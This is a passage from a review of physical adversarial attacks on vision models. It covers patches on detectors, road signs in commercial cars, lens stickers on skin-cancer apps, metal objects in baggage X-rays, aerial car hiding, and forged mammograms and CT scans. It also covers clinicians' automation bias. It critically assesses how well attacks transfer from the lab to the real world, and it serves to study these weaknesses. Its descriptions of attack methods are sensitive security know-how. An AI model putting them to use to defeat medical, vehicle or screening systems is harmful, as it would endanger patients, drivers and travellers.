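|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% |
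| SSD | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

Patches lost most of their effect when photographed in the real world (first two columns), but the last two columns suggest that size explains much of the drop. The pasted patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, while a photographed patch typically covered about 2%. Among small patches, those computed for Faster R-CNN did better when photographed than when pasted, although the pasted and photographed patches still differed in size and background. Photographed patches that covered 10% to 20% of the image often did about as well as pasted ones, but this comparison is rough because there were only 9 to 22 such photographs per detector.

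Patches usually appear small when people photograph a scene freely, so the low overall rates are realistic for that setting. They are less informative about cases where an attacker can bring the patch close to the lens.

Success rates were much higher when any false detection on the patch counted, with photographed patches fooling the detector they were computed for 20% to 43% of the time. But the detectors often reported kites on patches of both shapes, doughnuts on round patches and televisions on square ones. A bright card with no adversarial pattern might have caused some of the same mistakes, and Braunegg and colleagues did not photograph one as a control.

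When photographed patches were tested on detectors other than the one used to compute them, the detectors reported the intended object between 0% and 14% of the time. Patches computed on SSD worked better on Faster R-CNN (14%) than on SSD itself (6%), so full access to a model does not guarantee that a patch will work best on that model.

Photographs are expensive to collect, and each captures only one size and position of patch. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, took a middle course. They started from 14,651 real road signs in street photographs from around the world and worked out each sign's angle and lighting, so that software could draw any patch onto it realistically. Lighting enters through a simple formula:

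P' = αP + β

P is the patch as computed, and P' is the patch as drawn. The numbers α and β set the contrast and brightness, and the software estimates them from the colours of the real sign. To check the method, the researchers photographed 44 pairs of signs, with and without a real patch, and chose the settings that best reproduced the photographs.

Hingun and colleagues tested three detectors with full access to them, computing one patch for each type of sign. A patch 10 inches square raised the share of missed or misread signs from 4% to 15% on Faster R-CNN, from 19% to 34% on YOLOF and from 14% to 32% on DINO. Two patches of 10 by 20 inches raised the share to 50%, 73% and 63%, respectively. On a stop sign 36 inches wide, the small patch covers about 9% of the surface and the two large ones together cover about 37%. Hingun and colleagues note that earlier demonstrations on stop signs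 had used patterns about as large as the two large patches combined, which helps explain the high success rates of those demonstrations.

They also repeated the usual laboratory method, pasting a patch onto a clean drawing of a sign and placing the drawing on a background photograph. They used a simpler version of the benchmark, with 11 types of sign, for this test.

| Detector | Small patch, drawn sign | Small patch, real sign | Two large patches, drawn sign | Two large patches, real sign |
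|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73% | 39% | 99.6% | 82% |
| YOLOF | 89% | 39% | 100% | 86% |
| DINO | 57% | 28% | 96% | 84% |

The laboratory method exaggerated attack success every time, most of all for small patches. It also poorly predicted which signs were most at risk, because the signs that were easiest to attack as drawings were often not the easiest to attack in real scenes. Lighting mattered more than angle. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised success by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN, probably because an unadjusted patch is brighter and more vivid than anything else on the sign.

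REAP adds its patches to images digitally, so it leaves out printing errors and motion blur. The attacker computed each patch from only 5 images of the sign, or 50 in the simpler version, so a better attack might do more damage. Adding random colour changes and noise during optimisation made almost no difference.

### Traffic-sign recognition in cars on sale

All these experiments used detectors that researchers can download. But *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs without access to the model. Such demonstrations usually involved one car, so they did not show whether the result was typical.

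Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from major brands, all from 2023 or 2024. One recognised both stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour speed limit signs, one recognised only stop signs, and two recognised only the speed limit signs. The researchers tried to hide the signs using three published attacks that had transferred between vision models in earlier physical tests: RP2, the 2018 sticker attack on stop signs, and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. They computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN.

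The researchers tested 30 combinations of three attacks, two substitute models and five pairings of car and sign. They ran each combination three times on an empty rooftop car park in bright sun, starting beyond the distance at which the car normally detected the sign and driving at 5 miles per hour. The attack failed if the dashboard displayed the sign when the driver would need it. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

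Two combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 failed in all three, a success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car. One used RP2, whose original transfer rate was only 18.9%. FTE, which had an original rate of 89.8% and a reported success against an unnamed commercial car, failed in all ten of its combinations. Published transfer rates therefore did not predict which attack would work on a product.

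Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because none of the original code was public. Two of the rebuilt attacks matched or exceeded their published success rates and the third came within three points, so flaws in the rebuilt versions are unlikely to explain the failures.

The researchers traced part of the difference to how cars store signs. They displayed a sign in front of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four models still responded as if the sign were there. These cars store a sign's type and position as soon as they detect it, and keep both until they have passed that position. Ordinary tracking software usually drops an object within about three seconds.

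To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To create a false sign, it has to work only once. Wang and colleagues express the chance of hiding a sign throughout an approach as

SysHA = product over segments i of ( fᵢ )^( d / (n·v·t) )

The formula divides the detection distance d into n segments, and fᵢ is the share of frames in segment i in which the attack works. The car's speed is v, and t is the time the car needs to store a sign. The exponent is the number of chances the car gets to store the sign in each segment.

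Suppose an attack has an independent 50% chance of working in each frame, and the car has five frames in which to detect a sign. The attack hides a real sign only if it works in all five frames, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. It creates a false sign if it works in at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. A paper that averaged over frames would report 50% for both.

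The researchers applied the formula to printed attacks on a stop sign, filmed outdoors at distances from 30 metres down to zero. They averaged the results over common speeds and over storage times of up to one second. The transfer columns are averages over six other detectors.

| Attack | White-box, average over frames | White-box, with memory | Transfer, average over frames | Transfer, with memory |
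|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

With full access to the detector, the RP2 attack hid the sign in every frame beyond 25 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The average success rate is therefore misleading, because almost any car would have detected the sign before reaching it.

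The formula wrongly treats the chances as independent. A pattern that fools a detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, so the true success rate should be higher than the formula predicts. The road test also suggests this, since every combination worked either all three times or never.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation either, because the fourth car had no such memory and all six attacks on it still failed. Its detector may differ too much from the public ones in design and training data for the attacks to work. Memory did not help the car that was fooled, because the two successful attacks hid the stop sign throughout the car's approach.

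The low speed probably made it easier for the cars to detect the sign. A car takes over 20 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour but less than four at 30, so at the lower speed it has about six times as many chances to detect the sign. The same attacks might succeed more often at normal speeds, although blur and vibration would also increase.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high, because it counts all the sales of five brands when they tested only four models, each from a different brand. The study is still much broader than the earlier single-car tests, and it suggests that these hiding attacks are unlikely to be a general threat to existing cars.

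The findings are less reassuring about false signs, which the researchers did not test on the cars. Their formula gave SIB's version of that attack a success rate of 87.6% with full access and 64.2% on other detectors, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for hiding attacks. The effect of a car displaying a wrong sign depends on the driver and the rest of the vehicle.

### Newer detectors and driving models

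Attacks have also improved since those that Wang and colleagues tested. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) optimises a patch on two detectors at once, as Thys and colleagues had suggested. The paper reports that the patches caused large drops in accuracy on detectors and datasets not used to optimise them, and that they still worked after being printed and photographed.

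*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) does something similar for people. It tests seven detectors on two sets of photographs. Detection accuracy was lowest when the target had the same architecture as the model used to compute the patch, much as in 2019. The main measurements come from patches pasted into photographs, and the physical test is a demonstration. Neither paper tests the commercial systems on which the earlier attacks failed, so it is unclear whether the improvement on public detectors matters on the road.

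Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model instead of a separate sign or pedestrian detector. The model describes the scene in words and proposes an action such as braking. A patch can therefore do harm without making any particular object disappear. According to *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, it may corrupt the model's description of the scene and lead to an unsafe action. The paper compares several of these models in CARLA, a driving simulator, where each can be tested with the same patch on the same street.

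*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that older physical attacks transfer poorly to these models because those attacks disrupt only the early, visual stages of processing. Its camouflage pattern led several models to give wrong driving commands from a range of viewpoints. The paper reports that the pattern outperformed earlier attacks by 30% on its chosen measures, but this relative gain does not measure how often a car would receive a dangerous command.

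An attacker cannot stick a patch on the sky or on a moving lorry, so *PhysPatch* (2025) first identifies surfaces in the scene where a patch could plausibly go, then adjusts the patch's shape and pattern. It also repeatedly crops and resizes the image during optimisation, always keeping the patch in view, so that the pattern does not depend on one framing.

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a patch computed for one driving model also works on others. This is the central question for a real attacker, because manufacturers do not publish their models. The answer should be treated with caution, because in sign recognition, attack success on public models greatly overstated success on commercial products, and tests on simplified scenes overstated it further. A simulator such as CARLA reproduces perspective and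 changing light, but it does not include a physically printed patch or a real camera lens.

### What would hold for a fixed camera

Many of the obstacles to attacks on the road come from movement, and most of them would disappear in clinics, which take images in a standardised way. Yuan and Zhang found that an attack's success rate often drops sharply outside a narrow range of views, but that is little protection if every image falls within the range. In the 2018 tests, the poster fooled Faster R-CNN about twice as often indoors as outdoors, which suggests how much stable conditions can help an attack.

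Lu and colleagues' objection to cropped images also doesn't apply to many medical classifiers, which do receive images filled by the subject, such as one eye, one chest or one mole in a standard position. The 2017 experiment on sign classifiers is a poor model of a car's vision system, but in this respect it is closer to how classifiers are used in a clinic.

Even when nothing moves, the tests suggest that a patch would still need to cover enough of the picture, be in the right place and, if the camera records visible light, be printed in roughly the right colours. An attacker without access to the model would also face the problem of transfer, meaning that a patch designed for one model may not work on another. Most of the attacks on commercial cars failed for this reason, even in bright, steady light in an empty car park.

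However, memory protects cars only when their vision systems receive a series of images. A model that assesses a patient from a single photograph lacks this protection.

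## Physical tests in clinics, baggage screening and aerial imagery

Few researchers have tested medical models by physically changing the patient or the camera, but pen marks on skin and a nearly transparent sticker on a phone's lens have changed the output of skin-cancer software. In other fields, researchers have used metal objects to cause errors in models that search X-ray images of baggage, and printed sheets to make cars harder to detect from the air. The baggage and aerial attacks worked well when the object or pattern was in its planned position, but were often much less effective when it was somewhere else.

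### Ink on the skin

The simplest physical tests use unoptimised marks. In 2019, Kügler and colleagues released PADv1, a set of skin images from eight people, with 51 images of clean skin and 111 of skin marked with dots and lines in pen or paint. Across 25 networks, the marks reduced accuracy by 30.8% on average and changed half of all diagnoses. More diagnoses changed than became wrong, so some marks must have corrected an error or replaced one wrong answer with another.

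PADv1 is too small to give a reliable error rate for a clinic. Images from the same person are likely to resemble one another, so 111 marked images from eight people provide less evidence than 111 from different patients. None of the images showed a suspected melanoma, so the test provides little evidence of how often a pen mark would make a model miss a cancer. Nobody had confirmed the diagnoses by examining tissue under a microscope.

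Doctors often outline or mark a mole in violet ink before removing it. In a 2019 study in *JAMA Dermatology*, Winkler and colleagues tested how this ink affects a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. They ran the classifier on images of the same 130 moles, 107 benign and 23 melanomas, with and without the ink.

Adding ink raised the number of benign moles the classifier wrongly flagged from 17 to 58 out of 107. It also raised the number of melanomas caught from 22 to all 23, so the ink pushed the classifier towards "melanoma" in general. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the images, false alarms fell to three. A likely explanation is that surgeons mark suspicious moles more often than harmless ones, so a model trained on clinical photographs can learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer.

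These results support studying patches as a stress test, because ordinary ink caused serious errors in an approved product without any attacker. However, neither kind of ink came close to causing the near-total failure that optimised patches produced in digital tests.

### A sticker on the phone's camera

In *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*, Oda and Takemoto (2025) tested three phone apps against a version of the lens attack that Finlayson and colleagues imagined in 2018. They describe this as the first real-world demonstration against deployed medical apps. DermoApp gives a yes-or-no answer for melanoma. SkiniveMD, meant for health professionals, covers more than 50 skin conditions, and Blemish Types sorts moles and other marks into seven classes.

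The transparent stickers carried a pattern of faint coloured dots. A lens cannot focus on something touching it, so the dots blur into a slight change of colour over parts of the picture. The effect is somewhere between a patch and a universal pattern of faint noise. The researchers had no access to the apps' models, so they computed 11 patterns on 11 substitute networks trained on public skin images.

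The researchers displayed images of melanomas and benign moles on a monitor instead of photographing patients, and held the device in a fixed mount facing the screen. They tested DermoApp on 100 melanoma images and 50 benign mole images, and the other two apps, which took two to three minutes per image, on 20 of each. The table shows how often each app misclassified a melanoma, with ranges covering the 11 stickers.

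| App | Melanomas tested | Misread without a sticker | Misread with a sticker | Misread with a sticker, counting only those read correctly without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermoApp | 100 | 33% | 70–86% | 60–81% |
| SkiniveMD | 20 | 60% | 60–85% | 25–88% |
| Blemish Types | 20 | 15% | 50–70% | 41–65% |

Oda and Takemoto summarise their results as success rates of 50% to 80%, but those rates include mistakes that the apps also made without a sticker. These mistakes were most common with SkiniveMD, which misread 12 of the 20 melanomas (60%) without a sticker. Two of the stickers left that error rate unchanged. The last column excludes images that the app misread without a sticker, which leaves only eight for SkiniveMD. The evidence is strongest for DermoApp, where even the least effective sticker more than doubled the error rate.

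The scoring rule also made errors more likely. The researchers tried each image up to three times, and for DermoApp and Blemish Types they counted it as misread if any attempt gave a wrong answer. An app with an independent one-in-three chance of error on each attempt would give at least one wrong answer in three attempts about 70% of the time. The rule could also inflate the error rates measured without a sticker, though not necessarily by the same amount. For SkiniveMD, whose answers were unstable, the researchers used the most common answer instead.

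It is also unclear how much the exact pattern mattered. In digital tests, random dots left error rates close to their usual level, while the best computed pattern fooled other networks 83.5% of the time on average. But the table of physical results doesn't include a sticker with random dots. One computed pattern fooled other networks only 29% to 50% of the time in the digital tests, yet as a sticker it made DermoApp misread 73% of melanomas, SkiniveMD 70% and Blemish Types 60%. The pattern that transferred best digitally was the most effective sticker on only one of the three apps. Some of the effect may therefore come from placing any coloured film over the lens, which a test with a random sticker could settle.

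The stickers had little effect on benign moles. Without a sticker, the three apps misread 8%, 25% and 15% of them. With one, the rates ranged from 5% to 26%, and some stickers corrected earlier mistakes. The small effect on DermoApp may be largely due to how it reports results. In the digital tests, the patterns mostly pushed networks towards "vascular lesion", a class of marks formed by blood vessels. An app that only answers "melanoma" or "not melanoma" would be wrong if it mistook a melanoma for a vascular lesion, but its answer would still be correct if it mistook a benign mole for one.

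These stickers would therefore be of little use to a dermatologist who wanted harmless moles to look malignant. They would suit someone who wanted cancers to go unnoticed, such as a saboteur or a dishonest insurer. Patients who want to avoid an expensive appointment can ignore the app, though Oda and Takemoto suggest that poorer patients might manipulate it for this purpose.

Photographing a screen may have affected the results as well. DermoApp correctly classified 75.3% of the images without a sticker, although its developer reports 96.8%. SkiniveMD scored 57.5%, compared with a reported accuracy of about 90%, while Blemish Types scored 85.0%, above its reported 70.5%. A monitor has its own colours and pixel grid, and a flat picture of a mole does not reflect light as skin does. The mount also removed the small changes in distance and angle that occur when someone holds a phone.

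Even so, the study is closer to real use than the earlier medical experiments. The images passed through a real lens and sensor, and the researchers attacked finished products without knowing what models they contained. Most attacks on commercial cars with similarly limited access had failed.

### Metal objects in X-ray baggage scans

A printed pattern that works on a phone camera would be almost useless against an X-ray scanner. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, explain why with the standard formula for how X-rays weaken as they pass through a material:

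I = I₀ · exp(−μx)

I₀ is the beam's strength before it enters the object, and I is its strength when it leaves. x is the object's thickness, and μ measures how strongly the material absorbs X-rays, which depends on its density and the atoms it contains. If a plate lets through half the beam, a plate of the same material twice as thick lets through a quarter.

The formula contains no term for surface colour. A layer of ink is so thin that x is close to zero, so nearly the whole beam passes through and the pattern does not appear. Software adds the bright colours in baggage scans to indicate materials, with orange for organic substances such as clothes and plastics, and blue for metals. An attacker can therefore alter the scan only by changing an object's material, thickness, shape or position.

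Liu and colleagues used small metal objects and computed their shapes and positions near a prohibited item. They did not allow the objects to cover the item, since hiding a knife behind metal would not show a particular weakness in the model. Together the objects took up about 2% of the image.

They measured the effect with mean average precision, a common score for object detectors with a maximum of 100%. It combines the share of real items that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, then averages the result over all kinds of item.

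In digital tests on scans containing knives and scissors, four detectors scored between 65% and 74% on unaltered images. The attack, given full access to each detector, reduced those scores to between 19% and 23%. Unoptimised metal objects reduced them by only 6 to 12 points, so most of the effect came from the computed shapes and positions. On a second collection of scans, which included drinks, phones and laptops, the average drop was about 30 points. Detection of laptops hardly changed, probably because they are much larger than the metal objects.

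For the physical test, the researchers made 16 objects, packed them among ordinary belongings and scanned them with a commercial machine of a type used at stations and airports. They collected 80 images and tested them on detectors that the attacker had no access to. The table gives the scores of two of them: DOAM, which was designed for baggage scans, and Faster R-CNN, a general-purpose detector.

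| Test | DOAM | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial object | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Attack added to the image file | 30.3% | 27.2% |
| Real objects, best position | 33.2% | 24.7% |
| Real objects, slightly shifted or rotated | 51.0% | 57.4% |
| Real objects, placed at random | 76.2% | 75.6% |

Making and scanning real objects barely weakened the attack. They lowered detection performance slightly less than the digital objects on DOAM and slightly more on Faster R-CNN. Position mattered far more, with random placement causing only about a quarter of the drop seen with the best position. Plain objects had lowered detectors' scores by 6 to 12 points in the digital tests, so ordinary clutter may account for part of the 15 to 20 points still lost with random placement.

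Even a traveller who packs carefully cannot easily stop the contents from shifting before the bag reaches the scanner, or choose how the bag lies on the belt. The middle rows of the table are therefore probably more realistic than the best position, although a tightly packed bag might hold its arrangement better.

The scores also do not measure how many prohibited items would have escaped detection. The main version of the attack was designed to produce any wrong label. If the detector labeled a folding knife as a utility knife, the score fell, but the software would still have flagged a blade. False detections elsewhere in the bag also lower the score, and this version caused many high-confidence ones, which might draw attention to the bag at a real checkpoint.

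Liu and colleagues also tested a version meant to make items disappear into the background. In digital tests on DOAM, this version lowered the score less than the main attack did (to 38.8%, against 23.1%), but it was more dangerous for security because it caused more missed items (1,632 against 1,274). An item counted as missed unless the detector found it with at least 80% confidence, so the detector may have found some of these items with lower confidence.

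Only the scanner was commercial in what the researchers describe as a successful attack on a commercial inspection system. Manufacturers keep their detection software secret, so the researchers trained their own detectors on scans from the same type of machine. The experiment is good evidence that an attack can survive X-ray imaging. It is much weaker evidence that the objects would fool the software at an airport, because tests on commercial cars showed how much public and commercial models can differ.

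The same physics applies to medical X-rays. A printed pattern stuck on a patient's chest could not reproduce the patches from the digital chest X-ray tests. An attacker would need something dense enough to absorb X-rays, and would have much less control over the resulting image. Liu and colleagues mention hospital examinations as another possible target, but they tested only baggage. Their results make a physical attack on a chest X-ray model conceivable but don't show that it would work.

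### Printed sheets on and around cars

Aerial cameras record visible light, so printed patterns are possible again, but the camera is much farther away. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues tried to hide cars from a detector that searches aerial images. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

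The researchers tested two designs. The first was a sheet about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof. The second was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, so that someone could drive into a prepared space without altering the vehicle. They had full access to the detector, a version of YOLO adapted to overhead images.

Their main measure was the detector's objectness score, its confidence that a box contains an object. The table shows how much this score fell. The figures for printed patches are ranges because the researchers tested several cars in different conditions.

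| Scene and patch | Random pattern, pasted | Optimised pattern, pasted | Optimised pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Side street, strips on the ground | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
| Car park, roof | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

On the side street, the roof patch was no less effective printed than in digital tests, and it also worked on moving cars. The strips outperformed the roof patch digitally but did worse in physical tests. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that this is because a roof patch moves with the car, whereas small errors in placing the strips or parking the car change how the strips line up with the car.

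The car park results are harder to interpret. Each of the three cars appears in only one lighting condition, so the effects of the car and the light cannot be separated. The blue car, which stood in the shade, showed the largest drop, but the detector had been less confident about it even without a patch. On the white car, the score fell by 25%, half the drop that random patterns caused in the digital test, so the optimised pattern may have contributed nothing there.

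A lower score does not always prevent a car from being detected. In a published example from the car park, the unpatched cars scored above 0.9, and the researchers used a detection threshold of 0.5 when preparing their data. At that threshold, a car whose score fell by 25% from 0.9, to about 0.68, would still be detected, but one whose score fell by 79%, to about 0.19, would not.

Du and colleagues also added simulated snow, rain and fog during optimisation to try to make patches that tolerated bad weather. By their measure, these patches did worse than the simpler ones, even on test images with simulated weather. Woo and Lee repeated the digital experiment and reached the same conclusion. However, Woo and Lee's mean average precision scores support the opposite conclusion, because the patches optimised with simulated weather lowered the score more in all six comparisons. On images without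 added weather, for instance, the roof patch lowered the score from 56.2% to 4.1% when optimised with simulated weather and to 6.0% when optimised without it.

In the same results, a random roof patch reduced Woo and Lee's score from 56.2% to 20.0%. This 36-point drop compares with a 50-point drop for the optimised patch prepared without simulated weather. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the optimised patterns rather than to simple covering. By this measure, they are wrong about the roof patch, but their explanation fits a third design better. That design has strips on only two sides of the car, and random patterns accounted for 17 of the 45 points lost.

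Woo and Lee's table of printed patches repeats the figures of Du and colleagues, so it is not a second physical test. Physical evidence in this field remains limited. *CBA* (2023), a paper on attacks that alter the background around an object, called such work "somewhat scarce". Woo and Lee cite two later efforts to close the gap between digital and physical patches: a 2024 method for making printed patches look more like their digital versions, and a 2025 background patch designed to balance effectiveness against size.

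Du and colleagues present their results as a warning about satellite imagery, but a satellite is hundreds of kilometres away. The sharpest commercial satellite images have pixels that each cover about 30 centimetres of ground. At that resolution, the roof sheet would be roughly four pixels by three, and the strips would be narrower than one pixel. A detailed pattern would hardly be visible at that size, although a patch of unusual colour might still affect a detector.

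### Access, alignment and the clinic

The people best placed to carry out these attacks differ in how much they control. A traveller can pack the bag but does not control the scanner, and a car's owner can alter the roof but not the drone's height or the weather. A patient can draw on their own skin. Clinic staff have the broadest access in any of these settings because they can reach both the patient and the camera. One sticker on a shared camera could affect every later patient until somebody removed it. Someone using a skin-cancer app at home also controls both the skin and the camera, but usually has no reason to deceive the app.

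The attack's success in these tests depends mostly on whether the pattern stays aligned with the object it is meant to disguise. A steady camera helps the attacker, but it is not enough. The baggage scanner was as fixed as any clinical machine, yet the attack lost about three-quarters of its effect when the objects lay in random positions. The roof patch remained as effective while the car was moving, because patch and car moved together. In road-sign tests, stickers often failed even though they stayed fixed to the sign, because the distance, light or target model changed.

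A mark on the skin stays aligned with a mole however the doctor holds the camera. A sticker on the lens stays in the same place in the picture, but the mole may not, so the pattern has to work despite that movement. Oda and Takemoto computed their stickers for this by requiring each one to work on many different images, but the physical test used a fixed mount, so it did not test this tolerance much.

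These differences make skin and eye photography the most plausible medical targets for a physical attack. Both use visible light, the subject fills the picture, and staff can reach the lens. The experiments support this concern for skin, though only with images on a screen. Finlayson and colleagues imagined an attack on retinal cameras, but it has not been tested. The digital results for chest X-rays are a poor guide to what an attacker could do in the examination room, and altering the stored file would probably be easier.

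## Whether clinicians, drivers or surrounding systems catch the error

A vision model's error does harm only if nothing later in the process corrects it. In a hospital, a radiologist may look at the same scan and catch the error, but clinicians often defer to software that is wrong, and some approved products now clear normal-looking images without human review. A car's software compares each camera frame with earlier ones, so it can tolerate a brief failure, but not one that lasts until it is too late to brake.

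### Radiologists looking for altered mammograms

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested software and people on altered mammograms (breast X-rays). The researchers made the images with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network, the generator, produces fake images while another learns to tell them from real ones. One generator added signs of cancer to normal mammograms, and another removed them from mammograms of patients with cancer.

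The diagnostic model had an AUROC of 0.82 on unaltered images and classified 363 of 438 correctly. When those 363 were altered, it gave the opposite answer for 251 (69.1%). This happened in 42 of the 44 images where cancer was removed and 209 of the 319 where it was added. The model had detected only 44 of the 74 real cancers in the unaltered images, so a better model might behave differently.

Five breast-imaging specialists looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and labelled each one real, not real or unsure. They then studied 100 originals side by side with their altered versions and repeated the test on 440 new images.

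| Specialist's experience | Altered images spotted | Genuine images recognised | Altered images spotted after training | Genuine images recognised after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

The share of altered images a specialist spots means little without their false alarm rate. The least experienced specialist spotted 44% of the altered images but also failed to recognise 39% of the genuine ones as genuine, which is little better than guessing. The specialist with 12 years of experience spotted fewer altered images but almost never doubted a genuine one. Training improved this specialist's performance but worsened that of the least experienced specialist.

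Even the best result would be hard to use in a clinic, where altered images are presumably rare. If 100 of 100,000 mammograms were altered, a radiologist who spotted 71% of the altered images and wrongly suspected 6% of the genuine ones would catch 71 and raise about 6,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 85 would be correct.

Radiologists at work are also not looking for fakes, which should make them less likely to notice one, but they normally have the patient's notes and earlier scans for comparison. The researchers also shrank the images to about half their original height, so the test does not show what specialists would notice at full resolution.

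### Forged tumours in CT scans

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) asked radiologists for a diagnosis instead. The program cuts a small cube out of a lung CT scan, blanks out the centre and uses a GAN to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. A GAN trained on large nodules fills the gap with a tumour, and one trained on tiny harmless nodules fills it with healthy-looking tissue. The program then adds noise like the scanner's own and pastes the cube back.

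Three radiologists with two to seven years of experience each read 80 scans without knowing about the tampering. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with an added tumour, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans from which the program had removed one. On the untouched scans, they made one mistake in 60 readings.

A prize-winning lung cancer model did about as badly. It reported cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 with tumours removed. By Mirsky and colleagues' figures, it still reported cancer in the other four, though they describe the model as completely fooled.

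Warning the radiologists about the attack helped only a little. On 20 further scans, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed. Cruder forgeries, which the researchers made by pasting in tumours from other patients, were much easier to catch. One radiologist identified all ten fakes, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

These images are forgeries rather than adversarial patches. A patch exploits a difference between how a model and a person process the same image, whereas a forgery changes the medical evidence in the image. A model that reports a convincing fake tumour has correctly detected what the image shows, and a radiologist is misled by the same false evidence. Mirsky and colleagues trained their GANs to imitate tissue and needed no knowledge of the diagnostic model.

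Zhou and colleagues call their images adversarial, but the alterations also change the visible signs of disease. When the researchers scored the model against what the altered images appeared to show, its AUROC rose to 0.94, higher than on the real images.

Neither experiment therefore measures how often a clinician would miss a patch. Unless the patch covers the tumour, a radiologist can still see the tumour and probably the patch. Zhou and colleagues argue, without testing either claim, that sticker-like patches are often obvious and that an expert may catch faint noise because the model's answer does not match the image. In a small test by Foote and colleagues, one pathologist's diagnoses hardly changed when noise fooled the model, which supports the claim about noise.

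The forgery results also strengthen the critics' case. An attacker who can edit the stored scan can mislead both the model and the radiologist with a forgery, but probably only the model with a patch. The standard file format for medical scans lets a scanner attach a digital signature that would expose either kind of edit, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital archive use it.

### Clinicians who defer to the software

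A radiologist who can see the tumour may still accept the model's answer because of automation bias, which is undue trust in a machine's output, including a tendency to disregard evidence against it.

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

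| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect was large even among the most experienced radiologists, but the figures may differ in a clinic. The study used no real AI, and over months of use radiologists would probably stop trusting suggestions that are wrong 30% of the time. They could place more trust in a product that is nearly always right, which would help an attacker who fooled it only occasionally.

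*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found that experience protected some readers from AI errors. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI falsely flagged harmless features of the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Among moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each group had only three readers, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

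Warning people that a system is unreliable may not stop them from following its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another 2026 review, describes work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice despite such a warning. It also describes a pathology assistant that improved performance overall but led readers to follow incorrect suggestions on hard cases.

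AI software can also make a doctor more confident without changing the diagnosis. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they revised their assessments after seeing AI output. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. If a patch caused a model to classify an abnormal scan as normal, the result might likewise reassure a doctor who had correctly felt unsure.

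None of these experiments used a patch. They show that clinicians do not reliably catch wrong advice in general, but the results may overstate the danger from a patch that is easy to see. A strange coloured disc on a scan might make a radiologist distrust the software, while an ordinary AI error would not. The results are more relevant to a lens sticker whose blurred dots only tint the picture.

Whether anyone catches the error also depends on how the clinic uses the software. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three uses of AI in breast screening: as an assistant that advises the radiologist, as a replacement for one of two independent readers, and as triage that sorts scans by expected risk. An assistant can sway the radiologist who is supposed to check it. If AI replaces one of two readers, the remaining radiologist can form an opinion without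 seeing the model's answer, and a disagreement may reveal the error. Triage can remove the human check on scans that the software rates as low risk if nobody reads them.

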